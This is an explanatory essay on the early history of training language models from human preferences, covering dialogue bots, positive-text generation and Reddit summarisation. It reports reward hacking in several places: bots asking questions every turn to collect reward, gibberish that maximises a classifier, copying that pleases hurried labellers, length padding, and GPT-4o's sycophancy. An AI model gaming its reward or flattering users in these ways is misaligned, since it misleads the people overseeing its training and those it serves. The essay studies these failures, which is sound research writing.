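To score sentiment, they used a network that had learned to predict emojis in tweets, and gave each emoji a weight by hand.

The bots learned by Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward that will follow from each possible next word. This estimate is the word's Q-value. Training moves the estimate towards

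Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s is the conversation so far, a is the next word, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the conversation with that word added, and the maximum is over every word a′ that could follow. The discount γ, which was 0.5 here, makes later rewards count for less. At the end of a reply, the researchers added the user's response to the conversation before estimating what would follow, so the user's reaction could influence the value of the words that prompted it.

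The problem comes from using the maximum. Suppose all 20,000 words in the vocabulary would lead to a reward of 0, but the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate is close to 0, but the highest is around 4. The formula uses the highest, so with a discount of 0.5 it credits the previous word with about 2 points of reward that don't exist. Later updates pass the error back to earlier words.

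A bot that could keep talking to people would try the overrated word, get no reward and lower its estimate, but a bot trained on a fixed batch can't correct itself this way. The estimates are also least reliable for replies that are rare or missing in the batch, so training can push the bot towards replies for which it has little or no evidence. In this case, the batch came from many different models, which made gaps in the evidence more likely.

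To counter this, Jaques and colleagues started each bot from a pretrained dialogue model. They also estimated each future reward five times, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and used the lowest estimate. Most importantly, they added the KL penalty. If the pretrained model gives a word a probability of one in a million, choosing that word with near certainty brings a penalty of almost 14 points (the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8), which would easily outweigh the false gain of 4 in the example. Some versions also used Ψ-learning, which replaces the hard maximum with a smoother function of all the estimates.

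### The bot that kept asking questions

Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the finished bots for at least three turns each and gave 718 ratings. They rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, so the total could range from 5 to 35. The three versions with a KL penalty averaged between 13.98 and 14.67, while those without it averaged between 10.58 and 11.91. The cleanest comparison is between two bots that both used Q-learning with the cautious estimates, which scored 13.98 with the penalty and 11.07 without it.

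Without the KL penalty or the cautious estimates, the bot learned to earn rewards without pleasing the user. It asked a question every turn and always used the maximum length of 30 tokens, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?". Asking questions was the only part of the reward that did not depend on the user. The other parts required the user to respond well, or at least to have written something for the bot to match. The KL penalty discouraged these strings of words, and the bots trained with it made polite, cheerful remarks instead.

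After training, the researchers noticed that the bots' own messages had become more cheerful, which they hadn't asked for. They measured the change by counting phrases such as "you're not alone" and "I'm sorry". The bot trained to make people laugh became the most supportive and cheerful. Presumably, kind words had preceded happy replies in the training data.

The team also trained bots on one reward at a time. The bot rewarded for users' positive sentiment had the highest total, 15.40. A bot trained on manual votes, which users gave by clicking an arrow beside a reply, scored 13.00. The evidence for this ranking is thin, because the totals had margins of error of about 1.5 points either way and the sentiment bot was the best of eight. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals were a more scalable way to learn preferences than votes, because people found voting a burden and did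 it too rarely.

A more serious problem, noted in a footnote, is that the tuned bots got no better ratings than the pretrained model had before any reinforcement learning, even though they drew more positive reactions from users. The researchers suspected that their rewards left out much of what makes a conversation good.

### The untuned model stays ahead

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, tried again with about three times as much data. After they removed profanity, one-character messages and invalid inputs, 45,179 exchanges remained. They also chose their rewards more carefully, keeping only those of 30 candidate signals that were higher for replies people had voted up than for replies people had voted down. They dropped conversation length because it failed this test. The choice of implicit rewards therefore still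 depended on explicit votes.

This time, 80 crowdworkers gave 600 ratings after at least six turns with each bot. An appendix also lists the 2019 totals and a rating, omitted from the earlier paper, for the pretrained model those bots had started from. The two columns below are not directly comparable because the pretrained models, data and combined rewards differed.

| Bot | 2019 total | 2020 total |
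|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, untuned | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Combined reward, no KL penalty | 10.58–11.91 | 8.70–10.17 |
| Combined reward, KL penalty | 13.98–14.67 | 11.30–12.18 |
| User sentiment only, KL penalty | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Manual votes only, KL penalty | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User laughter only, KL penalty | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Avoiding repetition only, KL penalty | not tested | 15.48 |

The KL penalty helped again, but no tuned bot beat the model it started from. Training on sentiment also no longer beat training on votes, and the vote-trained bot was now ahead by a negligible 0.13 points. The best tuned bot learned to avoid repeating itself, which a program can measure without looking at the user's reaction.

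Repetition also partly explains why the tuned bots did poorly. The pretrained model scored 4.05 out of 7 for diversity, while the two bots with the combined reward and a KL penalty scored 2.65 and 2.30. Jaques and colleagues suggest that, with so little data, the bots settled on a narrow range of remarks that people had responded well to before. Saying "I'm so excited to meet new people" once may get a friendly answer, but repeating it over six turns becomes tiresome.

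Users nevertheless responded more warmly to these bots. On the 2020 study's combined measure of human reactions, the bot trained with Ψ-learning and the KL penalty was 0.25 standard deviations above average, while the pretrained model was 0.04 below. Yet the Ψ-learning bot's total rating was almost five points lower. Users' friendly replies were a poor guide to whether they thought the conversation was good, perhaps because people tend to answer a polite remark politely whatever they think of the speaker.

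The researchers still saw a use for the method where a developer wants a particular behaviour, such as politeness, even if the conversation suffers somewhat. They did not settle which reward would make people rate a chatbot more highly. Having many votes did not settle it either. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had probably contributed.

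## How did 5,000 comparisons teach a model to write positive text?

Jaques and colleagues had to guess which user reactions meant that a conversation was going well. When OpenAI first trained a language model on human comparisons, in 2019, it chose a goal that was much easier to state. The model continued a passage from a book, and people picked the most positive and happy continuation, which they could do without checking any facts. A sentiment classifier can also do this fairly well, so the researchers could test the whole procedure with one in place of human labellers. Earlier work at OpenAI also suggested that a language model would need few examples to learn what "positive" meant.

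### A network that had picked up sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network only to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable. As it processed the text, the network summarised the text so far in 4,096 numbers, called units.

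The researchers then used these units to classify film reviews, later a common benchmark for preference training, as positive or negative. A cut-off on the value of a single unit classified 92.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that on another set of film reviews, a classifier built on the network needed 11 labelled examples to match an earlier system trained on 6,920, and 232 to match the best previous result.

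The unit also affected what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues held it at 1, the network produced glowing reviews, and when they held it at −1, it produced mostly complaints. Some of the complaints still contained praise, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The researchers could not fully explain why a single unit came to represent sentiment, but it makes sense that the network learned sentiment, since knowing whether a review is favourable helps to predict its next words. What the network learned was also tied to reviews, and it did poorly at judging how similar two image captions were in meaning.

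A model has much less to learn from labels if it already represents the quality that people are judging. Ziegler and colleagues cite this result as a possible reason their style tasks needed so little data. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, so 5,000 choices carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of plain text. That is far too little to teach a network English, but it may be enough to indicate which of the qualities it already represents matter to the labellers. The team did not check whether GPT-2 had a sentiment unit of its own.

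### Book excerpts and four endings

Ziegler and colleagues started with the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, so that it would continue fiction with more fiction. This became the reference model. Each input was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and the model added 24 more. Labellers chose the happiest continuation in the sentiment task and the one with the most vivid physical detail in a second task, descriptiveness.

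Continuations with a fixed length of 24 tokens usually end mid-sentence, which makes them awkward to compare. The researchers therefore showed labellers only continuations that had a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut each one off at that full stop. During reinforcement learning, a continuation without such a full stop got a fixed reward of −1. On the rescaled rewards, this was one standard deviation below the average for the reference model's continuations.

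With four options, the reward model needs a slightly more general loss than the pairwise one:

loss = −log( e^r(x, chosen) / Σ e^r(x, y) )

The sum runs over all four continuations, and the fraction is the predicted chance that a person picks the chosen one. If all four have the same score, the prediction is 25% and the loss is 1.39. Raising the chosen continuation's score by 1 increases the prediction to 48% and lowers the loss to 0.74.

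The reward model was trained on each comparison only once, because repeated passes over so little data would have led it to memorise them. The policy then generated 2 million continuations during PPO training, or 400 for every comparison. Almost all of the policy's feedback therefore came from the reward model's predictions about text that no person had judged.

### Rehearsing with a simulated labeller

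To test how well this works when the right answer is known, Ziegler and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and treated its log-odds as the true reward. A score of 0 means the classifier gives the text an even chance of being positive, and a score of 8 means a 99.97% chance. A simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the higher score, and the policy learned from these choices without seeing the scores.

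With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. Early in training, the learned reward sometimes sped up progress, as Christiano and colleagues had seen in experiments with games and robots. This test used a smaller version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and a labeller that was always correct and consistent.

Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could also check how close PPO came to the best possible policy. They estimated that policy's average reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β), as the formula for the optimum requires. PPO fell well short of this after 2 million continuations, the amount used in the main experiments, but longer training closed most of the gap. The main experiments therefore probably stopped before the policy reached its optimum,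 even with a perfect reward.

This check works only near the reference model. A policy that kept only the best one in 3,000 of the reference model's outputs, in their original proportions, would have a KL divergence from it of 8 nats, the unit used when KL is calculated with natural logarithms. At 10 nats, it would keep only one in 22,000. As the divergence grows further, almost none of the sampled continuations resemble what the optimal policy would write.

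### The penalty as part of the task

The classifier also made it easy to test what happens without the KL penalty. The policy reached an average score of about 8, which means the classifier rated its output as almost certainly positive, but the output was gibberish. For three unrelated excerpts, the policy wrote the same string, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

This is the collapse that Korbak and colleagues later analysed. One might try to prevent it with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied output. Ziegler and colleagues tried this too, and got gibberish with a little more variety, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly." The KL penalty does more because it has two parts:

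KL(π, ρ) = −H(π) − E[ log ρ(y|x) ]

H(π) is the policy's entropy, so the first part has the same effect as the entropy bonus. The second part is the average negative log-probability that the reference model assigns to the policy's outputs. It penalizes the policy for producing text that has low probability after that excerpt under a model of fiction.

The human experiments depended on the penalty for departing from the reference model. The written instructions for sentiment told labellers to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, but did not mention whether a continuation made sense or followed from the excerpt. A cheerful sentence that would fit any story could therefore win every comparison. Only the reference model's probabilities favoured a sentence that belonged in a particular story, so the penalty helped define a good continuation. Choosing its strength meant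 deciding how much plausibility to give up for happier text.

Six years later, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the same reasons for using a penalty. It describes the penalty as common practice for keeping training stable, preserving fluency and limiting how much the model exploits flaws in the reward.

### Steering towards a fixed distance

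Ziegler and colleagues found that two runs with the same β but different random seeds could drift quite different distances from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. Comparing such runs is unfair because a policy that drifts further can usually get more reward. For the style tasks, the team therefore fixed the KL divergence and let β vary, with targets of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. Over 24 tokens, 10 nats means that the policy made the tokens it generated about 1.5 times as probable, on (geometric) average, as the reference model did.

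A simple controller adjusted β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of the experiments, gives the starting β as 0.15. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the policy has drifted to 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.153. If the policy were at 5.7 nats, the error would be −0.05 and β would fall by 0.5%, to about 0.149.

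The limit prevents one noisy measurement from changing the penalty much. But β can double in 35 batches of 1,024 continuations, less than 2% of a full run. Sudden jumps in the KL divergence are harder to control. Hugging Face switched to a different version of the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into changes in the network's weights. The new version applies a small constant differently, which made the early updates much larger. In one run with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, the KL divergence reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6.

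Few people use the controller now. According to *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, practitioners have returned to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training models to reason about problems with checkable answers omit the KL penalty. Lambert notes that Hugging Face removed the controller from its TRL training library in a rewrite, and that another training codebase, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05. PyTorch still documents a version of the controller.

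### What people preferred

For the final test, Ziegler and colleagues took 1,024 new book excerpts and showed labellers four continuations of each, two from each model. Three labellers each picked the best continuation, and the model chosen by the majority won that excerpt. The table shows how often the model trained on 5,000 comparisons won and lost. Its training comparisons were all between outputs of the untuned model and were collected before reinforcement learning began (offline collection).

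| Opponent | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 88% to 12% | 86% to 14% |
| Model trained on the review classifier | 77% to 23% | not tested |
| Model trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% to 52% | 47% to 53% |
| Model trained on 5,000 comparisons collected online | 50% to 50% | 48% to 52% |

The paper's introduction gives 86% for style tasks in general, but only the descriptiveness result matches that figure. Majority voting also makes the lead look larger than a single reader would find it. If each labeller independently preferred the tuned model on 78% of excerpts, the majority of three would prefer it on about 88%.

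Quadrupling the number of comparisons made no clear difference. Neither did collecting them online, with labellers judging the policy's latest outputs and the researchers retraining the reward model 19 times during training. With 1,024 excerpts, chance alone can shift an even split by about three percentage points either way, and differences between training runs could shift it further. The researchers gave no error bars because they had no estimate of the variation between runs. One descriptiveness model trained on 2,500 comparisons did badly, which they attributed to randomness in the reinforcement learning. The figure of 5,000 is therefore a rough guide, and the researchers considered even 2,500 enough for sentiment.

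Training with the simulated labeller took at least 20,000 choices, far more than training with people, but the two tests had different standards. In the simulation, the learned reward had to bring the policy close to what it could achieve with the true reward. The human test measured only which of two models people preferred, and nobody knows how much better a policy with perfect access to the labellers' preferences would have done.

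The win over the classifier-trained model is the most informative result, because that model was also trained to write positive text. The published samples suggest why it lost. In what appears to be a Viking story, the classifier-trained model has a character announce "I love this. I love this whole room." Another of its continuations ends with "You should read it again", as a book review might. The classifier had learned to recognise praise for a product, while the labellers were judging whether things were going well for the characters. In a sample from the model trained on the labellers' choices, a police constable greets three visitors with "his eyes twinkling as he listened to their tales".

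Seven of that model's nine published sentiment samples mention a smile, compared with two of nine from the classifier-trained model and none of nine from the untuned one. Nine samples are too few to measure how common this is, but smiling is an easy way to make almost any scene happier without straying far from ordinary fiction. The descriptiveness model had a similar habit of describing bodies and light. Given an excerpt in which a character looked behind her to see whether anyone was following, it introduced a name that the excerpt had not mentioned and continued "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight."

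OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) points out that the labellers who supplied the training data also judged the final test. Ziegler and colleagues call such evaluation perilous. The test shows that the model learned to please these labellers, but not that their choices captured what the researchers wanted. For a goal as simple as positive text, the labellers' choices probably came close to what the researchers wanted, and readers can judge the samples for themselves.

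Hugging Face repeated the training and matched the original code's learning curves for both style tasks very closely, even though it had to replace part of OpenAI's data, which had been lost or corrupted. The curves track scores from the reward model, so matching them does not test the 88% and 86% results with new readers.

### The flipped sign

During the project, a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. One would expect this to produce nonsense. Reversing the whole penalised reward gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the policy to move as far as possible from natural language. But Ziegler and colleagues report that the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Their account is brief, but the result makes sense if the penalty's sign flipped twice, once on its own and once with the whole reward. The policy then maximised

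−r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The penalty had its correct sign again, and only the preference reward was reversed. The best policy under this reward weights the reference model's outputs by exp(−r/β), so it favours fluent, plausible text that the labellers would like least.

The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative and never to choose one, even if its attitude was positive. The reward model therefore learned to give such text very low scores, which became the highest when the sign was reversed. The language model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

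Sign errors are easy to make in this kind of work. The paper's loss formula is missing a minus sign, and Hugging Face's worked example adds the KL penalty instead of subtracting it. Both errors are in the explanations; the matching learning curves show that the training code worked.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production when they notice a fault. A similar mechanism would have let any labeller stop a training run that was going wrong. This would help only if labellers saw the policy's outputs during training, as they do in online collection. In offline collection, labellers finish before the policy starts to change, so someone else would have to read its outputs.

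A recent alternative is to test the reward before training and monitor the run with a program. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes tests that found three ways to exploit a draft reward, including a fluent answer that received full marks without any computation. Training also stops automatically if, for instance, the variety of the outputs drops sharply or responses grow to more than twice their usual length. Those two checks might have missed the 2019 bug, since its output was fluent and had a fixed length. Scoring a few happy passages and a few obscene ones before training would have exposed the bug, as long as the test used the same faulty code as the training.

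## How did preference-trained summaries go from copying to beating human references?

Judging a summary is harder than judging whether a sentence is cheerful, because a labeller has to read the source, decide what matters in it and check the summary's claims against it. Ziegler and colleagues tried summarisation in the same 2019 project, with 12 times as many comparisons as they had needed for style, and their model learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Six of the eight researchers joined a second attempt the following year. That model mostly paraphrased, and labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the ones the posts' writers had supplied.

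### What 60,000 comparisons taught GPT-2

People who write long posts on Reddit often add a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". In 2017, Michael Völske and colleagues collected about three million of these posts, with their writers' summaries, into the TL;DR dataset. The summaries were free, but their quality varied widely. In one example from the 2019 paper, a fan writes several paragraphs about the effect of a singer's music and summarises them as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The project also used CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles used in earlier summarisation research.

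Ziegler and colleagues cut each post or article to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" at the end and had GPT-2 generate up to 75 tokens. Labellers saw four summaries at a time, each cut off at a line break between tokens 55 and 75, and picked the best. The instructions were to look for a useful summary that stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and to mark summaries down for any information not in the source. The instructions did not mention copying.

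The main model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on 60,000 comparisons, so it never trained on the human-written summaries. The researchers trained a second model only to imitate those summaries, and a third to imitate them before training on preferences. They measured how many of each model's sentences were copied word for word from the source, and they themselves checked 30 summaries per dataset for false statements.

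| Training | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Preferences only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation only | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation, then preferences | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Labellers liked the copying model very much. As in the style tasks, the final test decided each comparison by a majority vote of three labellers, using 1,024 articles or posts per dataset. The table below shows how often the model trained only on preferences beat each alternative.

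| Opponent | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 96% | 91% |
| Imitation only | 97% | 80% |
| Imitation, then preferences | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The last row shows that labellers preferred lead-3 summaries to those from the model trained on 60,000 comparisons. Lead-3 is a standard baseline that copies the first three sentences of the source and requires no training.

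Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because they were selective about what they copied. The model began 28.3% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". It may not have learned any of this from the labellers, because the pretrained model also skipped such openings, and the researchers could not establish that the reward model had learned anything more sophisticated than rewarding copying.

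### Why labellers rewarded copying

Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, because a sentence lifted whole from an article usually stays true. The models that paraphrased often swapped people's names or joined parts of different sentences into false statements. The pretrained model occasionally copied, and its copied summaries were accurate. If labellers chose those summaries for their accuracy, the reward model would learn to favour copying and the policy would copy more. On this account, the labellers correctly followed incomplete instructions.

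But the human-written summaries copied almost nothing, and labellers rejected them too. In its 2019 post, OpenAI reports that its researchers disagreed with the labellers and found these summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. It suggests that labellers, who wanted to work quickly, had adopted the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." They had four summaries to check each time, and finding a copied sentence in the source is easier than checking a paraphrase, which takes careful reading.

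Both explanations probably account for part of the 96%. Some Reddit summaries are bad, like the one about the singer. Length may also have mattered. The model's summaries were at least 55 tokens long, whereas a Reddit user could write five words, and the 2020 project found that its labellers tended to prefer longer summaries. Ziegler and colleagues did not adjust their results for length.

The model trained by imitation first also trained on preferences, but it copied only 6% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries. This is probably because it seldom copied when preference training began, and a policy can only be rewarded for things it writes. The KL penalty also held it close to a reference model that paraphrased. But its paraphrases were hardly more accurate than those of the model trained on imitation alone, and labellers still preferred the model that copied. It had the highest average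 ROUGE score of the trained models on both datasets, so ROUGE and the labellers favoured different models.

### Collecting labels during training

The summarisation models used online collection, so that the reward model would keep learning from the kind of summaries the policy was currently writing. Ziegler and colleagues set how many labels they required before the policy wrote its nth summary:

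l(n) = l₀ + (L − l₀) · (1 − (1 − n/N)²)

Here l₀ is the number of labels collected before training, L is the final number, and N is the 2 million summaries the policy writes in a full run. Halfway through, n/N is 0.5 and the last factor is 0.75, so three quarters of the labels due during training must already have been collected. If labelling fell behind schedule, training paused until the labels arrived, typically about half an hour after each request.

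On Reddit posts, the online model beat an offline model with the same number of labels by 64% to 36%, according to the paper's results table. The introduction gives 71%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. On news, the margin was 65% to 35%. The researchers also noticed that the offline Reddit model often wrote inaccurate summaries. They concluded that summarisation needed online data collection, although the style tasks had not.

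The evidence for the advantage of online collection is weaker than it looks. In the same table, the Reddit model trained online on 60,000 labels won only 40% of its comparisons with one trained online on 30,000. Doubling the data should not make a model worse, so this gap suggests how much two runs can differ by chance. It is almost as large as the advantage of online collection. The team could not afford to repeat runs with human labellers, and it admitted that a similar gap in ROUGE scores might be largely noise.

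The drawbacks of online collection were clearer. Labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning all ran at once, so a bug in any of them stopped everything, and it was hard to debug one without switching off the others. Quality control suffered most. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, tested them with questions whose answers trusted labellers had agreed on, but by the time someone failed, some of that person's choices might already have been used to train the reward model. The test questions also showed summaries by the original GPT-2, so they began to look different from the real work as the policy changed. Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality for most of the trouble and proposed collecting data in batches instead. Labellers judge a large batch of summaries, and the researchers train the reward model on their choices, then freeze it while they train the policy, which writes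 the next batch.

### A shorter summary and a slower labeller

Stiennon and colleagues adopted the batches but changed much else, starting with the data. From the three million Reddit posts, they kept those from forums that a general reader could follow and removed duplicates and posts with graphic content. They then kept only posts whose own summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, which left 123,169. The narrow range of lengths made it harder to mistake length for quality. About two thirds of the posts are about relationships, so the selection is not very varied. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the 2020 post that accompanied the paper, warns that the models can produce offensive or biased summaries because Reddit users also write offensive things.

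The model had to write a summary of fewer than 48 tokens that conveyed the post as faithfully as possible to someone who would read only the summary. Copying the opening sentences is a poor way to do this. A post about a quarrel may begin with the ages of the people involved and how they met, and a summary that copies those details has no room left for the quarrel.

The researchers hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, which removed the financial reason for the 2019 shortcut. They trained new labellers, gave them a shared chat room for questions, held individual video calls with them and kept checking how often the labellers' judgements matched their own. Before seeing a post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to overlook once one knows the story. They then read the post and indicated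 on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

Each batch mixed summaries from the current policy, the model it had started from, Reddit users and several baselines. After each batch, the team retrained its models on all the data collected so far. The final dataset, which OpenAI published, has 64,832 comparisons.

The policies were also newer and larger. They resembled GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 774 million in 2019. Each first learned to imitate the filtered Reddit summaries, then wrote a million summaries during PPO training. The 2019 project had used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues found that two separate networks reached a clearly higher reward. They measured this gain only by the reward model's score, so it shows better optimisation rather than better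 summaries.

### Beating the Reddit users

To test the models, labellers compared their summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written:

| Model | Preferred to the human-written summary |
|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, imitation only | 43% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, human feedback | 61% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, human feedback | 70% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, human feedback, adjusted for length | about 65% |

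The 61% and 43% became the project's best-known result because the smaller model had about a tenth as many parameters as the larger one. A model that imitated the Reddit users perfectly would write summaries just like theirs and win half the time. Imitation can do a little better than that if the model always picks its most probable word, which filters out some of the oddities of individual writers. But making the model larger mainly makes it a better imitator, so there was never much reason to expect 61% from size alone. The comparison shows the limits of learning from these Reddit summaries, but it is weaker evidence of what imitation could do with better examples.

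The adjustment for length was needed because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models responded by writing summaries close to the longest length allowed. Stiennon and colleagues fitted this formula to the labellers' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( q_A − q_B + c · log( length_A / length_B ) )

Each q is the quality of one source of summaries, such as a model or the Reddit users, and c measures how much labellers favour length. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and only the difference in quality remains. A win rate of 70% corresponds to 0.85 inside the brackets and 65% to 0.62, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of the larger model's lead on this scale. The correction assumes that extra length helps every model equally, so it may understate the quality of a model that uses the extra words for relevant facts.

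Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The models trained on human feedback beat those trained by imitation on all four, most of all on coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for an imitation model of the same size and 23% for the summaries written by Reddit users. Some of its other summaries still contained false statements.

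The copying model of 2019 beat the human-written summaries 96% of the time. The 2020 models were better but won much less often, because the filter had removed the shortest and worst Reddit summaries and the labellers had learned to read more carefully. A win rate against human references depends heavily on who wrote the references and who is judging, so it cannot be compared across studies. OpenAI thought its models had probably not reached human level, since people can write better summaries than those in either dataset.

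### The same model on news articles

Stiennon and colleagues then tested the models on CNN/Daily Mail news articles without further training. Labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7 instead of choosing between pairs, because the summaries differed too much in length for a fair comparison. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on the news summaries, although its summaries were only about half as long. After adjusting for length, the team ranked its summaries above the human-written ones.

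This transfer suggests that the model had learned more than how to write about relationships. However, its pretraining text included news articles, and the human-written news summaries were easier to beat than they seem. The researchers' carefully trained labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary, as labellers had in 2019.

On the seven-point scale, the articles' first three sentences averaged 6.23 and the human-written summaries 5.54. The copied sentences were longer, at 475 characters against 314, but the team estimated that copied text of equal length would still score slightly higher than the summaries, at 5.68. In a sample of 143 judgements, the researchers found 20 in which a labeller had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of these, the human-written summary left out one of the article's main points, and in 10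 it included information that was not in the article.

The cause was how the dataset was made. Its "summaries" are highlights that news sites published next to the article, for readers who could already see the headline. The dataset leaves the headline out, so a labeller who sees only the article will reasonably mark down a summary that omits what the headline said or adds a fact from elsewhere.

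Some of the preference for copied news summaries in the 2019 result was therefore probably sound judgement. The explanation that labellers were cutting corners fits the Reddit posts better, because simple baselines that copied text from the post did poorly in the 2020 tests.

### What the reward model could detect

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what the reward model had learned to reward, which the policy's wins in comparisons don't show. They asked labellers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher than the original. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time and the smaller one 79.4%. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, so the larger model was nearly as sensitive to small improvements as people were. It was noticeably less reliable when the edit made a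 summary shorter.

In a second test, the researchers reversed the roles of the people in human-written summaries, so that "Anna lied to Ben" would become "Ben lied to Anna". ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, gives both versions the same score. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time and the smaller one 92.9%. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for both tests.) The reward models must therefore have been using word order, and probably the post as well. Still, a complete reversal is a crude error, and the mistakes a trained summariser makes may be harder to spot.

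The reward models also worked on news summaries, which they had not been trained on. They agreed with labellers' preferences 62.4% of the time at 1.3 billion parameters and 66.5% at 6.7 billion. Labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the larger model had little room to improve on this measure.

ROUGE did much worse, and its agreement with labellers fell as the summaries improved. When both summaries came from imitation models, labellers chose the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, that fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with them 62% of the time. ROUGE measures closeness to a reference summary, so this is what one would expect. Moving closer to the reference usually improves a summary that is worse than it, but closeness is no longer a guide to which of two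 summaries is better once both are better than the reference.

The team also tried best-of-N sampling, using either ROUGE or the reward model to choose the summary. With ROUGE, summary quality stopped improving sooner and at a lower level. Selecting by the reward model eventually failed too, but only under much stronger optimization.

### Which change did the work

Between the two projects, the researchers changed the posts, the length limit, the labellers, how they collected labels, the starting point, the value network, and the model's size and pretraining. They never undid these changes one at a time, so any ranking of their importance is an inference.

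The number of labels is the easiest explanation to rule out. The 2019 project used 60,000 choices among four summaries, and the 2020 project used 64,832 choices between two. A choice among four can carry twice as much information as a choice between two, so the later project had, if anything, less information from its labels. In the 2020 project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

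Size helped but cannot be the main explanation. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points of accuracy, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy beat the smaller one. But the smaller policy had less than twice as many parameters as the 2019 model, and its summaries still beat those written by Reddit users. A 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human summaries did not manage that. What the newer models had learned in pretraining may have mattered more than their size. Most of the 2019 model's paraphrases were false, and a model that could already keep track of who did what would need less correction from labellers. Nobody tested the old GPT-2 with the new labels, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the newer models.

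The wholesale copying most likely stopped because the models were first trained to imitate human-written summaries. The 2019 team had already found that starting this way cut copied sentences on Reddit from 71% to 6%, even with its flawed labels. In 2020, the imitation and human-feedback models both copied less than the purely pretrained ones. But the 2019 model that started from imitation still hadn't learned to paraphrase correctly. Only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, and labellers disliked the results.

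The change in labelling is the most likely to have been decisive. Reinforcement learning moves a model towards whatever labellers reward, and in 2019 they preferred copied text to accurate human-written summaries that the researchers thought better. A more effective optimiser could not have fixed this and might have produced more copying. In 2020, labellers no longer preferred text copied from Reddit posts. The shorter limit may partly explain this, since three copied sentences seldom fit into 48 tokens, but hourly pay, training and having to read each summary separately also discouraged labellers from using the old shortcut.

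It is harder to say how much of this was due to collecting labels in batches, because nobody compared batched with online collection using the same labellers. Batches did give the team time to find bad labels before training on them. Other researchers reproduced the main Reddit results with open models in 2024, but they reused OpenAI's comparisons, so their work can't separate the effect of label quality from that of other factors either.

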